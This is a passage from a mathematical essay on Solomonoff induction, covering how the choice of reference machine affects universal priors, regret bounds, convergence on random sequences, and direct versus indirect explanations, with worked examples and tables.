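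Suppose the data are all 1s. The first false program has half the total weight and predicts every bit correctly until bit $n_1 + 1$, where it predicts a 0. $M_U$ therefore gives the actual 1 a probability of at most one half. The second false program, which now has about half of the remaining weight, fails in the same way at bit $n_2 + 1$, and so on. $M_U$ makes twenty such predictions, even if $M_V$ was already giving 1s a high probability long before the first of them, and its total log loss ends up exactly 20 bits higher than that of $M_V$.

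The construction allows any dates, such as the first twenty bits or bits a billion apart. If all twenty false programs instead switch to 0s on the same date, the loss comes in a single prediction, in which $M_U$ gives the actual bit a probability of less than one in a million. Log loss weighs every bit equally, so the cap doesn't specially protect the predictions that someone cares about most. Universality doesn't limit the constant either, because $U$ is still universal with a million false programs in place of twenty, and $a$ is then a million.

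Even without such a contrived construction, a universal prior can give unusually high probability to a change on particular dates. Hutter shows that after $n$ 1s in a row, $M_U$ gives a 0 a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Part of the reason is that a program that prints $n$ 1s and then a 0 need only be about as long as the shortest description of $n$. For most $n$ this probability is less than $1/n$, up to the same factor, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions. In Hutter's example, where each 1 stands for a sunrise, $M_U$ gives the end of the world a higher probability on day $2^{20}$ than on a comparable random day. The bound on total loss limits how large and how frequent these jumps can be. But which numbers have short descriptions depends on the machine, so the jumps can fall on different days for different machines.

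### Fixing the machine first or the sequence first

A simpler machine $U$ keeps the loss small on any chosen sequence $s$, whether $s$ is a finite string or a computable infinite sequence. $U$ has two codes: 0 prints $s$, and 1 starts $V$. $M_U$ then gives every prefix of $s$ a probability of at least one half, so its total loss on $s$ is at most one bit, however long or irregular $s$ is.

The translation costs show where the complexity has gone. Running $V$ on $U$ costs one bit. In the other direction, if $s$ is a finite string, the invariance theorem gives

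$$K_V(s) \le K_U(s) + b = 1 + b,$$

so $b$ is at least $K_V(s) - 1$. If $s$ consists of a million random bits, $b$ is almost certainly close to a million or more. An interpreter for $U$ has to contain $s$, or some other description of it, because $U$ does.

This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, which has the form

$$\text{for all } U, V \text{ there is a } c \text{ such that for all } x:\ |K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

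The constant depends on the two machines being compared but not on the string. Sterkenburg separates two uses of the theorem that this makes easy to confuse. If one first fixes the machines and then follows an ever longer sequence, the difference between the two complexities per bit tends to zero, because the constant is divided by a growing length. With a constant of 617 bits, the complexities can differ by up to 0.617 bits per bit after 1,000 bits, but by only about 0.0006 after a million. If one first fixes the sequence and then varies the machine, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything".

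He makes the same point about priors. For fixed machines, $M_U(x)$ and $M_V(x)$ differ by at most a constant factor, so their $t$-th roots converge as the length $t$ of $x$ grows. For a fixed $x$, choosing different machines can make the ratio anything. Someone with a finite data set and no agreed machine therefore gets no numerical bound from the theorem. The theorem is most useful to someone who commits to a machine before seeing the data, and only if the data are long compared with the constant.

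The two-code trick also works for predictors. If code 0 starts a machine whose output distribution is that of some computable predictor, and code 1 starts $V$, the resulting universal prior's total log loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than one bit. Sterkenburg extends this to approximations that limit the number of computation steps. For any computable prediction method, one can define a universal machine that runs only that method within the limit. Every computable method then counts as an approximation to some universal prior, so he considers that description meaningless.

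A natural reference machine would rule out such tricks, but Rathmanner and Hutter admit that a formal definition of "natural" is hard to agree on. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* still lists the free choice of machine as a puzzle, although Hutter points to an attempt by Markus Müller to make the prior unique.

### Does shared background knowledge shrink the constant?

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine matters for short sequences, since for any short $x$ and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. But they argue that nobody really predicts from a short sequence, because a forecaster who has seen ten observations of a new kind also has a lifetime of earlier ones. In the extreme case, the forecaster could put all of scientific knowledge, $y$, in front of $x$. The combined sequence $yx$ is long, so the choice of machine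 should hardly affect the prediction. One can also supply $y$ as an extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis given $y$, which they regard as nearly equivalent in theory.

This argument has some force if the machines are fixed in advance. Suppose $y$ is a record of a billion bits that $M_V$ predicts with negligible loss, and the regret of $M_U$ is at most 617 bits. Divide the record into a million blocks of 1,000 bits. $M_U$ can lose a bit or more on at most 617 of them, so the chance of picking such a block at random is less than 1 in 1,600. But a forecaster's next question is not drawn at random from these blocks, and it may well concern something the record barely covers. In that case, the record has done little to bring the two priors' predictions on that question closer together.

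A bound on future errors that Hutter reports also supports the reply to some extent. If a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data, the expected error still to come after observing $x$, a string of $n$ items, is at most

$$\bigl(K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)\bigr)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the complexity of $\mu$ given $x$. In his example, every observation is the same image, which has a complexity of a million bits. The bound on total error allows about a million errors. After one image, however, the rest of the sequence is simple to describe, because a short program can copy what has already appeared, and the new bound allows only a constant number of errors. So past data can make a complex hypothesis cheap. But the additive constant in the bound still depends on the reference machine, and a longer $x$ doesn't reduce it.

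The reply fails outright if the choice of machine can depend on $y$. Let code 0 print all of $y$ followed by some absurd continuation $z$, and let code 1 start $V$. Suppose $M_V$ has a total loss of 1,000 bits on $y$. After $y$, the program that prints $z$ has a posterior share of

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 2^{-1000}/2} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-1000}},$$

so $M_U$ is all but certain of $z$. A longer record makes this worse, because $M_V$ loses more bits on it while the program that prints $z$ loses none.

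In his own version of the reply, Hutter claims only that predictions from $yx$ are less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines, and he would presumably reject this machine. It is certainly strange relative to $V$, since its interpreter has to contain a description of $y$ and $z$. But the reply then depends on the restriction to reasonable machines, which no amount of background knowledge can replace.

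Background knowledge can still directly shorten the program needed for translation. If $y$ includes a manual for $V$'s language, a program for $U$ with access to $y$ only needs instructions for finding and applying the manual, rather than a whole interpreter. On most machines people use, these instructions might take far fewer bits than the interpreter, but their length again depends on $U$.

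## How much weight an embedded prior keeps as data arrive

Before any data arrive, the branch of $M_U$ that runs $V$ has weight $2^{-a}$, where $a$ is the length in bits of the program that makes $U$ run $V$. Each new bit of data raises or lowers that branch's share of the total weight, depending on whether $M_V$ predicted the bit better or worse than the rest of $M_U$ did.

### The posterior share of a universal prior

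The decomposition by codes that Wood and colleagues use gives $M_U(x) = 2^{-a}M_V(x) + R(x)$, where $R$ collects all the components outside $V$'s branch. The posterior share of $V$ is therefore

$$s(x) = \frac{2^{-a}M_V(x)}{M_U(x)}.$$

The share $s(x)$ expresses the regret of $M_U$ relative to $M_V$ in another form. If that regret is $r$ bits, then $s(x) = 2^{r-a}$. The share is $2^{-a}$ when the two total losses are equal, and it doubles with each additional bit of regret. It would be 1 if the regret ever reached its cap of $a$ bits.

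The share also determines how far $V$'s branch controls the next prediction. A mixture averages its components' predictions in proportion to their shares, so

$$\frac{M_U(x1)}{M_U(x)} = s(x)\,\frac{M_V(x1)}{M_V(x)} + \bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)\frac{R(x1)}{R(x)},$$

where $R(x1)/R(x)$ is the prediction of the remaining components. Subtracting $V$'s prediction from both sides leaves $1-s$ times the difference between the remainder's prediction and $V$'s. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predictions of $M_U$ and $M_V$ differ by at most $1-s$. A share of 0.99 forces them to within 0.01 of each other. A share of 0.01 forces almost nothing, although the two may still agree because the remainder happens to predict the same thing as $V$.

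### Why the share has a floor and a ceiling

Both limits follow from the definitions, and both come from copies of $U$ inside $U$.

The ceiling on $s$ comes from $U$'s copy of itself. If the copy's code has $c$ bits, its share is always $2^{-c}$. If $V$ is a different machine from $U$, the copy lies outside $V$'s branch, so $s$ cannot exceed $1-2^{-c}$. The same ceiling applies to every other component of $M_U$, universal or not.

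For the floor, look inside $V$'s branch. $V$ can run $U$ at a cost of $b$ bits, so a program for $U$ can begin with the $a$-bit interpreter for $V$, continue with $V$'s $b$-bit interpreter for $U$, and then give any program for $U$. These programs contribute $2^{-(a+b)}M_U(x)$, again a constant share. All of them belong to $V$'s branch, and therefore

$$2^{-(a+b)} \le s(x) \le 1-2^{-c}.$$

No data can eliminate an embedded universal prior, because any two universal priors dominate each other, as Sterkenburg notes in his 2018 thesis.

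One can also ask for the share $t(x)$ that $U$'s branch has within $M_V$. It equals $2^{-b}M_U(x)/M_V(x)$, so

$$s(x)\,t(x) = 2^{-(a+b)}.$$

Data that double one share halve the other, so when $s$ is close to its floor of $2^{-(a+b)}$, $t$ is close to 1. Nearly all of $M_V$'s remaining probability then comes from its copy of $U$. By the argument above with the machines exchanged, $M_V$ predicts almost exactly as $M_U$ does, and $s$ stops falling. The two priors' predictions can differ greatly only while $s$ is well away from both $2^{-(a+b)}$ and 1.

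The floor may be too low to matter in practice. With Tromp's figures for the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, $a$ is 130 and $b$ is 617, so the floor is $2^{-747}$, or about $10^{-225}$. If a branch's share falls that low, later data must favour the branch by about 747 bits to bring its share back to one half.

### A worked example

Let $a = 10$, $b = 12$ and $c = 8$, and suppose that the weights of all the codes sum to 1. $V$'s branch then starts with a share of 1/1024, so its odds against everything else are 1:1023. If the data favour $V$ over everything else by 14 bits, the odds are multiplied by $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ and become 16,384:1023, or about 16:1. The branch's share rises to about 0.94, and the predictions of $M_U$ and $M_V$ can now differ by at most 0.06.

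The table shows the share at other stages. $V$'s lead is the number of bits by which the data favour it over the remainder, and it is negative when the data favour the remainder. The largest possible gap uses the tighter of the two limits, $1-s$ and $1-t$.

| $V$'s lead over the remainder (bits) | $V$'s share | Largest possible gap between the predictions of $M_U$ and $M_V$ | Regret of $M_U$ relative to $M_V$ (bits) |
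|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.00000024 | 0.001 | −12.00 |
| −11 | 0.00000048 | 0.500 | −11.00 |
| 0 | 0.00098 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 9.00 |
| 14 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 9.91 |
| 17 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 9.99 |

$V$'s share here stays between $2^{-22}$, about one in four million, and 255/256. So $V$ can never fall more than about 12 bits behind the remainder or get more than about 18 bits ahead of it, however long the sequence is. Most of the regret builds up while $V$'s share is small. By the time the share reaches one half, $M_U$ has already lost 9 of the 10 bits it can ever lose to $M_V$.

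A learner that isn't universal has no such lower bound on its weight. Laplace's rule, for example, loses about 103 bits in total on the first 100 bits of the alternating sequence 0101..., while a program that prints the pattern loses none. If the two began with equal weights, the odds against Laplace's rule are then about $10^{31}$ to 1. Each further pair of bits multiplies those odds by slightly more than four, so the rule's share of the weight tends to zero. An embedded universal prior avoids this because it has its own program for the alternating pattern, and for any other pattern that some component of $M_U$ can exploit.

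### Agreement on data from a computable source

The share often matters less in the long run, because different universal priors come to make the same predictions. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state the convergence theorem in two parts. Let $M$ be any universal prior, and suppose a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data. With probability 1, the difference between the probabilities $M$ and $\mu$ give to the next bit being 1 tends to zero, and the ratio of the probabilities they give to the bit that actually comes next tends to 1. Solomonoff proved the first part and Gács the second.

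The ratio result holds only for the bits that occur. In an example from the same paper, the source produces a 1 at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac12 n^{-3}$, and has a 45 per cent chance of never producing one. After a long run of 0s, $M$ predicts a 1 with probability about $2^{-K(n)}$, which is at least of the order of $n^{-2}$. Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, but $M$ overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$.

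Dominance is enough to prove the theorem, because it makes any event that is possible under $\mu$ also possible under $M$. In his thesis, Sterkenburg applies a classical result of Blackwell and Dubins to this fact and shows that, with $\mu$-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $M$ assign to any event tends to zero as data arrive. This includes events about the entire infinite future, not just the next bit. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), Hutter explains that a single prior can converge to every computable measure because different measures have different typical sequences, so the data determine which measure $M$ approaches. He adds that for prediction it isn't important in itself that the mixture belongs to its own class.

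Hutter and Muchnik also bound how long the agreement can take. They measure the distance between two predictions by

$$h = \bigl(\sqrt{M(0\mid x)}-\sqrt{\mu(0\mid x)}\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\sqrt{M(1\mid x)}-\sqrt{\mu(1\mid x)}\bigr)^2,$$

where $M(1\mid x)$ is the probability of a 1 after $x$. The expected sum of $h$ over all time is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of $\mu$ in $M$. Suppose that the source is a fair coin with a 20-bit code in $M$, so that $\ln(1/w)$ is about 13.9. Whenever $M$ gives either bit a probability of 0.7 or more, $h$ is at least 0.042, so the expected number of such mistakes is at most 330. Their new result is that a much larger number is very unlikely. The chance of exceeding the limit $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$ by a further $k/\varepsilon$ mistakes, each with $h$ at least $\varepsilon$, is at most $e^{-k/2}$. For the coin, that puts the chance of 570 or more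 mistakes below 1 per cent.

$M_U$ and $M_V$ are both universal, so both converge to $\mu$ and therefore to each other, even if $s$ is not near 1. The remainder $R$ also contains universal priors, so it converges too, and the division of weight then makes no difference to the prediction.

If $\mu$ generates the data, the share $s(x)$ converges with probability 1 to a limit between the floor and the ceiling. The expected value of $M_V(x)/\mu(x)$ after the next bit never exceeds its current value, which makes the ratio a supermartingale, and nonnegative supermartingales converge with probability 1. The same holds for $M_U(x)/\mu(x)$, which dominance keeps above a fixed positive number. So $M_V(x)/M_U(x)$ converges, and $s(x)$ with it. Once both priors predict the source well, further data barely change their ratio. In the example above, the share might settle near 0.94 or near 0.00001, depending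 on the source and the particular sequence.

Sterkenburg mentions a subjective reading of the theorem, that each computable predictor in the mixture assigns probability 1 to the mixture's predictions converging to its own. He finds this reading harder to apply to semimeasures. Because $M_V$ is a semimeasure and may lose probability at each step, the reading does not straightforwardly apply to the convergence of $M_U$'s predictions to those of $M_V$.

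### Sequences on which two universal priors never agree

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. Sterkenburg proved in his 2018 thesis that for every pair of universal predictors, there are sequences on which the two disagree permanently. This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which fixes a computable source and covers almost all of its sequences, because Sterkenburg chooses the sequence after fixing the two predictors.

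The limits on $s$ restrict how $M_U$ and $M_V$ can disagree forever about the actual bits. Suppose that $M_U$ repeatedly gives the bit that occurs a probability of 0.6 while $M_V$ gives it 0.5. Each time, $M_U$ gains 0.26 bits on $M_V$ and $s$ falls by a factor of 1.2. With $a + b = 22$, this can happen at most 83 times unless $M_V$ recovers some of the loss on other bits. So if the disagreement lasts forever, each prior must keep recovering its losses. The share of $V$ then rises and falls forever, and we can't decide between the two priors however much data we collect.

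Every computable measure assigns such sequences total probability zero, because both priors converge to that measure with probability 1. No computable sequence is among them either, since both priors learn every computable sequence. Anyone who believes that some computable process generates the data can therefore ignore them. But someone who relies on universal priors because the regret bound holds for every sequence has no comparable guarantee that the choice between $U$ and $V$ will eventually stop affecting the predictions.

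### A random sequence that defeats a universal prior

Hutter and Muchnik showed that some of these exceptions are random sequences, which pass every statistical test that a program can carry out, including the law of large numbers. They use Martin-Löf's standard definition of a random sequence, in a form given by Levin. A sequence is random relative to $\mu$ if, for some constant $C$, $M$ gives no initial part of it more than $C$ times the probability that $\mu$ does.

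By this definition, if $\mu$ has weight $w$, its posterior share $w\,\mu(x)/M(x)$ stays at or above $w/C$ on a random sequence. So a sequence is random relative to $\mu$ exactly when $\mu$'s share never falls below some positive number. According to Hutter and Muchnik, two earlier publications contained a faulty proof that the predictions of $M$ converge to those of $\mu$ on all such sequences. Hutter had already shown in 2003 that dominance alone could not settle whether they do.

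The construction uses a fair coin as $\mu$ and starts from any universal prior $M$, first defining a sequence $\omega$ bit by bit. The $n$-th bit is 0 if appending 0 gives a string whose probability under $M$ is at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. By induction, $M$ assigns the first $n$ bits of $\omega$ a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. This is immediate if the $n$-th bit is 0. If it is 1, the string before it has a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ and the 0 branch has a probability above $2^{-n}$, so less than $2^{-n}$ is left for the 1 branch. The fair coin assigns the first $n$ bits a probability of exactly $2^{-n}$, so $M$ never assigns them more than the coin does, and $\omega$ is therefore random relative to the coin.

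Every sequence can be read as a binary fraction, which makes it a point between 0 and 1. Because the rule gives a 0 whenever possible, $\omega$ is in a sense the leftmost random point. No program can compute $\omega$, but one can approach it from the left. Low estimates of $M$ allow too many 0s, which puts the estimated point too far to the left. As the estimates rise, the point moves right and never goes back.

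The component that spoils the predictions, $\nu$, is the fair-coin measure restricted to points below $\omega$. It assigns each string $x$ the length of the part of $x$'s interval that lies below $\omega$. A program can approximate these lengths from below by following the estimates of $\omega$, so $\nu$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and may be a component of a universal prior.

Along the sequence $\omega$, $\nu$ predicts every 0 better than a fair coin does and every 1 worse. If the next bit is 0, $\omega$ lies in the left half of the current interval. The right half is then entirely above $\omega$, where $\nu$ has no mass, so $\nu$ assigns probability one to a 0. If the next bit is 1, the whole left half lies below $\omega$ but only part of the right half does, so $\nu$ assigns a probability below one half to a 1.

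Finally, Hutter and Muchnik mix $\nu$ with the original prior:

$$M'(x) = \tfrac{8}{9}\,\nu(x) + \tfrac{1}{9}\,M(x).$$

$M'$ is universal because $M$ is. Consider a point at which the next two bits of $\omega$ are 0 and 1. Then $\omega$ lies between a quarter and a half of the way across the current interval, so $\nu$ has given the data so far at least a quarter of the coin's probability, while $M$ has given them at most the coin's probability. The share of $\nu$ in $M'$ is therefore at least

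$$\frac{\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac19} = \frac23.$$

Because $\nu$ assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 0, $M'$ assigns it at least 2/3, but the correct probability is 1/2. In a random sequence, the pair 01 begins at about a quarter of all positions, so the error keeps recurring and does not converge to zero.

Why doesn't $M'$ learn to disregard $\nu$? An artificial case shows the arithmetic. Let $r$ be the fraction of the current interval that lies to the left of $\omega$, which is also the ratio of $\nu$'s probability for the data so far to the coin's. Start with $r = 0.4$, and suppose that $M$ agrees exactly with the coin. The next bits are then 0, 1, 1, 0, after which $r$ is 0.4 again. (The real $\omega$ does not repeat, but each step works in the same way.)

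| $r$ before the bit | Next bit | Probability from $\nu$ | Share of $\nu$ | Probability from $M'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.881 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.865 | 0.392 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.828 | 0.224 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.808 |

The four probabilities in the last column multiply to 1/16, the coin's probability for four bits, so over the cycle $M'$ neither gains nor loses relative to the coin, even though each of its predictions is wrong by more than 0.1. In the real $\omega$, the share of $\nu$ can fall arbitrarily close to zero just before a long run of 0s, but each 0 in the run then doubles $r$, and the share recovers.

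The result doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because $\nu$'s predictions keep going wrong indefinitely only on $\omega$. If a coin produces a sequence to the right of $\omega$, the weight of $\nu$ falls to zero at the first bit where the two sequences differ. If the sequence lies to the left, $\nu$ assigns the same probabilities as the coin from that bit on. The coin produces $\omega$ itself with probability zero.

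The result also holds when the prior comes from a reference machine. Such a machine could use the codes 0, 10 and 110 to start a machine for $\nu$, and 111 to start $U$. This gives $\nu$ a weight of 7/8 instead of 8/9, and the resulting prior gives a probability of at least 7/11, about 0.64, instead of 2/3.

### How far the failure extends

It is easy to make a prior fail when 8/9 of its weight is on a specially designed component. The argument works only if $\nu$ has more than 4/5 of the weight, so that the limit stays above one half. Hutter and Muchnik give a second argument that works with an arbitrarily small weight. It uses another component, whose probability on $\omega$ keeps alternating between the coin's and half the coin's. If the ratio of $M$'s probability to the coin's converges on $\omega$, adding a little of this component makes the ratio oscillate. So the original prior or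 the altered one must fail to converge, but the argument doesn't show which. The lasting error it guarantees also shrinks with the added weight.

They left open whether some better-chosen universal prior might converge on every random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, showed that no universal mixture does. Every prior $M_U$ is a universal mixture, so no choice of reference machine avoids the problem. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended the 2007 argument and one of Lattimore and Hutter's arguments from the fair coin to any computable measure that satisfies a boundedness condition. He sees the results as further reason to doubt that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. That seems right if the standard is success on every random sequence, but the results don't affect someone who only wants to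 succeed with probability 1 on data from a computable source.

A mixture that is not universal can converge on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, build such a mixture, $W$, by removing components that lose too much probability. The probabilities a component assigns to strings of length $n$ must sum to more than $1-1/n$. If they don't, $W$ sets the component's probability to zero for strings of that length and longer. Computable measures always pass because their sum stays at 1. The component $\nu$ eventually fails because its sum is fixed at the number between 0 and 1 that $\omega$ represents, while the required sum rises towards 1.

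Every embedded universal prior eventually loses some probability, because a lower semicomputable prior that never did would be computable, and no computable prior is universal. $W$ converges on all random sequences by discarding priors that lose probability, including all the universal priors that $M_U$ can never eliminate. As a result, $W$ no longer dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how fast it converges on individual sequences.

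On $\omega$, the fair coin keeps a positive share of $M'$ for ever, yet the predictions of $M'$ never settle on one half. Predictions can also converge to those of a measure whose share tends to zero. Hutter and Muchnik prove that, for every universal prior, there are non-random sequences on which its predictions still converge to those of a computable measure. For example, suppose a coin gives 1 at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 n^{-1/2}$. This probability approaches one half, so with probability 1 the predictions of $M$ approach those of a fair coin. But the small biases add up, and the fair coin's regret relative to the true source grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $n$, so its share of $M$ tends to zero.

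## Direct and indirect explanations of the same data

Whether the branch of $M_U$ that runs $V$ gets most of the weight depends on the data and on what else $M_U$ contains. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered someone with a definite view of how some data arise. A universal prior can contain that view directly, as a program that computes its predictions, and this program has substantial weight if the view is simple. The prior can also contain the view indirectly, through a program that itself acts as a prior and gives the view a good share of its own weight. Christiano expects indirect explanations to dominate for realistic data and the usual universal priors, mainly because a reasoning program could start from better weights than random programs supply.

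### A language that needs every character ten times

Christiano's example is a badly designed programming language in which each character has to appear ten times before a program does anything non-trivial. Let $V$ be a reasonable machine and $U$ a version of it with this defect. If a hypothesis takes $k$ bits to write for $V$, writing each bit ten times gives a program of $10k$ bits for $U$. The alternative is to start with an interpreter for $V$. The interpreter takes $c$ bits in $V$'s language, hence $10c$ bits in $U$'s, and the original $k$-bit program follows it. Since the interpreter reads that program as data, the program needs no repetition. The total is $10c + k$ bits, and

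$$10c + k < 10k \quad\text{exactly when}\quad k > \tfrac{10}{9}\,c.$$

For an interpreter of 100 bits, the break-even point is at about 111 bits.

| Length of the hypothesis for $V$ (bits) | Direct program for $U$ | Interpreter plus original program |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 111 | 1,110 | 1,111 |
| 112 | 1,120 | 1,112 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

At $k = 1{,}000$ the indirect program is 8,000 bits shorter, so its weight is $2^{8000}$ times as large.

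Tromp's figures for the lambda calculus give a rough break-even point for a real language. His interpreter for the lambda calculus, written in the lambda calculus itself, takes 232 bits, so the indirect explanation is shorter for programs of 258 bits or more. His 176-bit program for the primes is below that length and would take 1,760 bits directly and 2,496 through the interpreter. His 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter would take 8,290 bits directly and 3,149 indirectly.

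If the language required $r$ copies of each character instead of ten, the break-even point would be $rc/(r-1)$. This is $2c$ if the language doubles each character, and $11c$ if it makes programs only a tenth longer than necessary. As $r$ grows, the break-even point falls towards $c$ but never reaches it. So however wasteful $U$ is, an interpreter helps only with hypotheses longer than the interpreter.

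All this depends on $U$ accepting unrepeated input once the interpreter is running. A machine that required repetition throughout would not be universal. It would need ten bits of input for each random bit of output, so on data from a fair coin its prior would lose about ten bits per bit of data, while the fair-coin prior would lose one. This regret would grow without limit, but dominance requires it to stay bounded. A universal prior based on a bad language therefore always contains a way around that language.

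The invariance theorem depends on the interpreter. If $U$ had only the tenfold copies, $K_U$ would be ten times $K_V$, and no constant would bound the difference for all strings. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that, by the same theorem, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence only by a constant. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program on $V$, the interpreter lowers the upper bound on $M_U$'s total log loss from 10,000 bits to 2,000.

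The choice of route also affects what $M_U$ predicts. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two hypotheses, which take 200 and 203 bits on $V$ and disagree about the next bit. Their tenfold copies take 2,000 and 2,030 bits, so the odds between them are $2^{30}$ to 1, or about a billion to one. Through the 100-bit interpreter they take 1,200 and 1,203 bits, so the odds are 8 to 1. The indirect programs outweigh the direct ones by a factor of about $2^{800}$, so $M_U$ gives the longer hypothesis a probability of about 1/9. With a 500-bit interpreter, the indirect programs would take more than 5,000 bits, so the direct ones would dominate and the longer hypothesis would get a probability of about one in a billion.

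Xu makes a related point in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with python^10, a modified version of Python whose shortest programs use the command `exec` to run ordinary Python code. For example, if Python required ten copies of each character outside quotation marks, `exec("")` would grow from eight characters to eighty, but using it would still shorten any program of nine characters or more. If python^10 had some security property that ordinary Python lacks, its shortest programs would not have that property, because they would all use `exec`. Properties built into the rules of the reference machine may thus fail to hold for the programs that have most of the weight in the prior.

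### The condition for an embedded prior to lead

The same comparison works for any two machines. Write $M_U(x) = 2^{-a}M_V(x) + R(x)$ as before, with $R$ for everything outside $V$'s branch. The branch has more than half of the weight exactly when $2^{-a}M_V(x)$ exceeds $R(x)$. After taking logarithms, this becomes

$$a - \log_2 M_V(x) \;<\; -\log_2 R(x).$$

The left side is the number of bits the translation takes plus the log loss of $M_V$. The right side is the log loss of all the other components combined, which already includes their prior weights. If the left side is lower by $d$ bits, $V$'s share is $1/(1+2^{-d})$.

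Because $R$ is a sum, $V$'s branch has to outweigh all the other components together. A component with a code of $c_i$ bits and a log loss of $L_i$ bits has a total of $c_i + L_i$ bits, and the log loss of $R$ is at most the lowest of these totals. It is lower still if many components have totals near the lowest. For example, 1,024 components with totals of 2,010 bits each contribute as much to $R$ as one component with a total of 2,000 bits.

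The condition shows when the switch to the interpreter happens in the tenfold language. Suppose a 1,000-bit program on $V$ prints the data, which look random to any shorter program, and $U$ has a 30-bit code for a fair coin, which is a 3-bit code written ten times. Describing $n$ bits of data with the coin takes $30 + n$ bits. The interpreter followed by the right program takes 2,000 bits and the tenfold copy takes 10,000, however long the data. The coin therefore gives the shortest description for the first 1,970 bits, and $M_U$ predicts little better than chance. After that, the interpreter and its program are always shorter. Without an interpreter, the coin would have given the shortest description until bit 9,970.

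$M_V$ on its own would have found the pattern after about 1,000 bits. Over the next 970 or so bits, $M_U$ keeps losing about one bit per prediction, while $M_V$ loses almost nothing. Nearly all the regret that a translation overhead of 1,000 bits allows builds up in this stretch.

A single branch can also fail the condition even though embedded priors as a group satisfy it. If $U$ has interpreters of equal length for a hundred slightly different versions of $V$, and all the versions predict equally well, no version has a share above 1 per cent. To find out whether embedded priors lead, one must add up the contributions of all such branches, counting each program once, and compare the total with that of the remaining programs. The answer again depends on how one groups the programs.

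### A learner's weights as a code

Christiano says there is no sharp line between direct and indirect explanations, and he treats the distinction as an aid to intuition. A coding argument shows how blurred the line is.

If a learner mixes hypotheses $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ with positive weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that sum to at most 1, each hypothesis can be given a codeword, with shorter codewords for hypotheses with more weight. Wood and colleagues use the K-C theorem to turn a mixture into a machine. The theorem covers the case in which requests for codewords of specified lengths arrive one at a time and later requests are not known in advance. As long as the sum of $2^{-k}$ over the requested lengths $k$ stays at or below 1, a program can meet every request without making any codeword the beginning of another.

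The method is to keep a list of free strings, starting with the empty string. For each request, we take the longest free string that is no longer than the requested length, extend it with 0s to that length, and add the unused side branches to the list. Suppose the requested lengths are 3, 1, 3 and 2. The first codeword is 000, which leaves 1, 01 and 001 free. The next three codewords are 1, 001 and 01. These four use up all the available room, since $1/8 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 1$.

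If a program can only approximate the weights from below, it requests a codeword of $k+1$ bits for hypothesis $i$ as soon as its estimate of $w_i$ exceeds $2^{-k}$. The requests for hypothesis $i$ take up less than $w_i$ of the code space in total, so all the requests can be met. For example, a hypothesis with weight 1/1000 gets an 11-bit codeword once the estimate passes 1/1024. In general, the shortest codeword is at most two bits longer than $-\log_2 w_i$.

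Now put together a program from three parts: a routine that assigns and decodes the codewords, a program of $\ell_w$ bits that lists the learner's hypotheses with their weights, and the codeword for hypothesis $i$. It looks up $\nu_i$ and runs it, with no inference at all. Therefore

$$K(\nu_i) \le \ell_w - \log_2 w_i + d,$$

where $d$ covers the routine and the two spare bits and depends on neither the learner nor the hypothesis.

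The learner's own total of program length and log loss is close to this. Its program takes about $\ell_w$ bits, and by the regret bound its log loss exceeds that of $\nu_i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$. For a learner that has put 90 per cent of its weight on $\nu_i$, the excess is only 0.15 bits below that limit. So once a learner has put most of its weight on a hypothesis, some direct program for that hypothesis has a total at most a constant number of bits larger than the learner's.

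This is consistent with the tenfold language, where the direct program took 10,000 bits and the indirect one 2,000, because 10,000 bits is the length of only one particular direct program, the tenfold copy. The interpreter followed by the 1,000-bit program also specifies a single way of generating the data and makes no inferences, so on its own it counts as a direct hypothesis. It belongs to an embedded prior only when grouped with all the other programs that begin with the same interpreter.

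A learner can work like the first of the two machines for Laplace's rule, which draws a bias and then runs it. The learner's program reads a codeword from its input and then runs the corresponding hypothesis. Every program in the learner's branch is then already a direct program, and nothing corresponds to the constant $d$, so comparing "the learner" with "its hypotheses" would compare the same programs with themselves.

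The coding argument does not remove the difference in odds. For the two hypotheses of 200 and 203 bits, $M_U$ gives odds of either 8 to 1 or a billion to one, and no regrouping can change one into the other. If the odds are 8 to 1, $V$'s weights govern the prediction, whether one calls the programs direct or indirect. The coding argument also requires every hypothesis to have positive weight. Laplace's rule spreads its weight over a continuum of biases, so each exact bias has weight zero and no codeword of finite length.

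### Can an inductor be shorter than the world it predicts?

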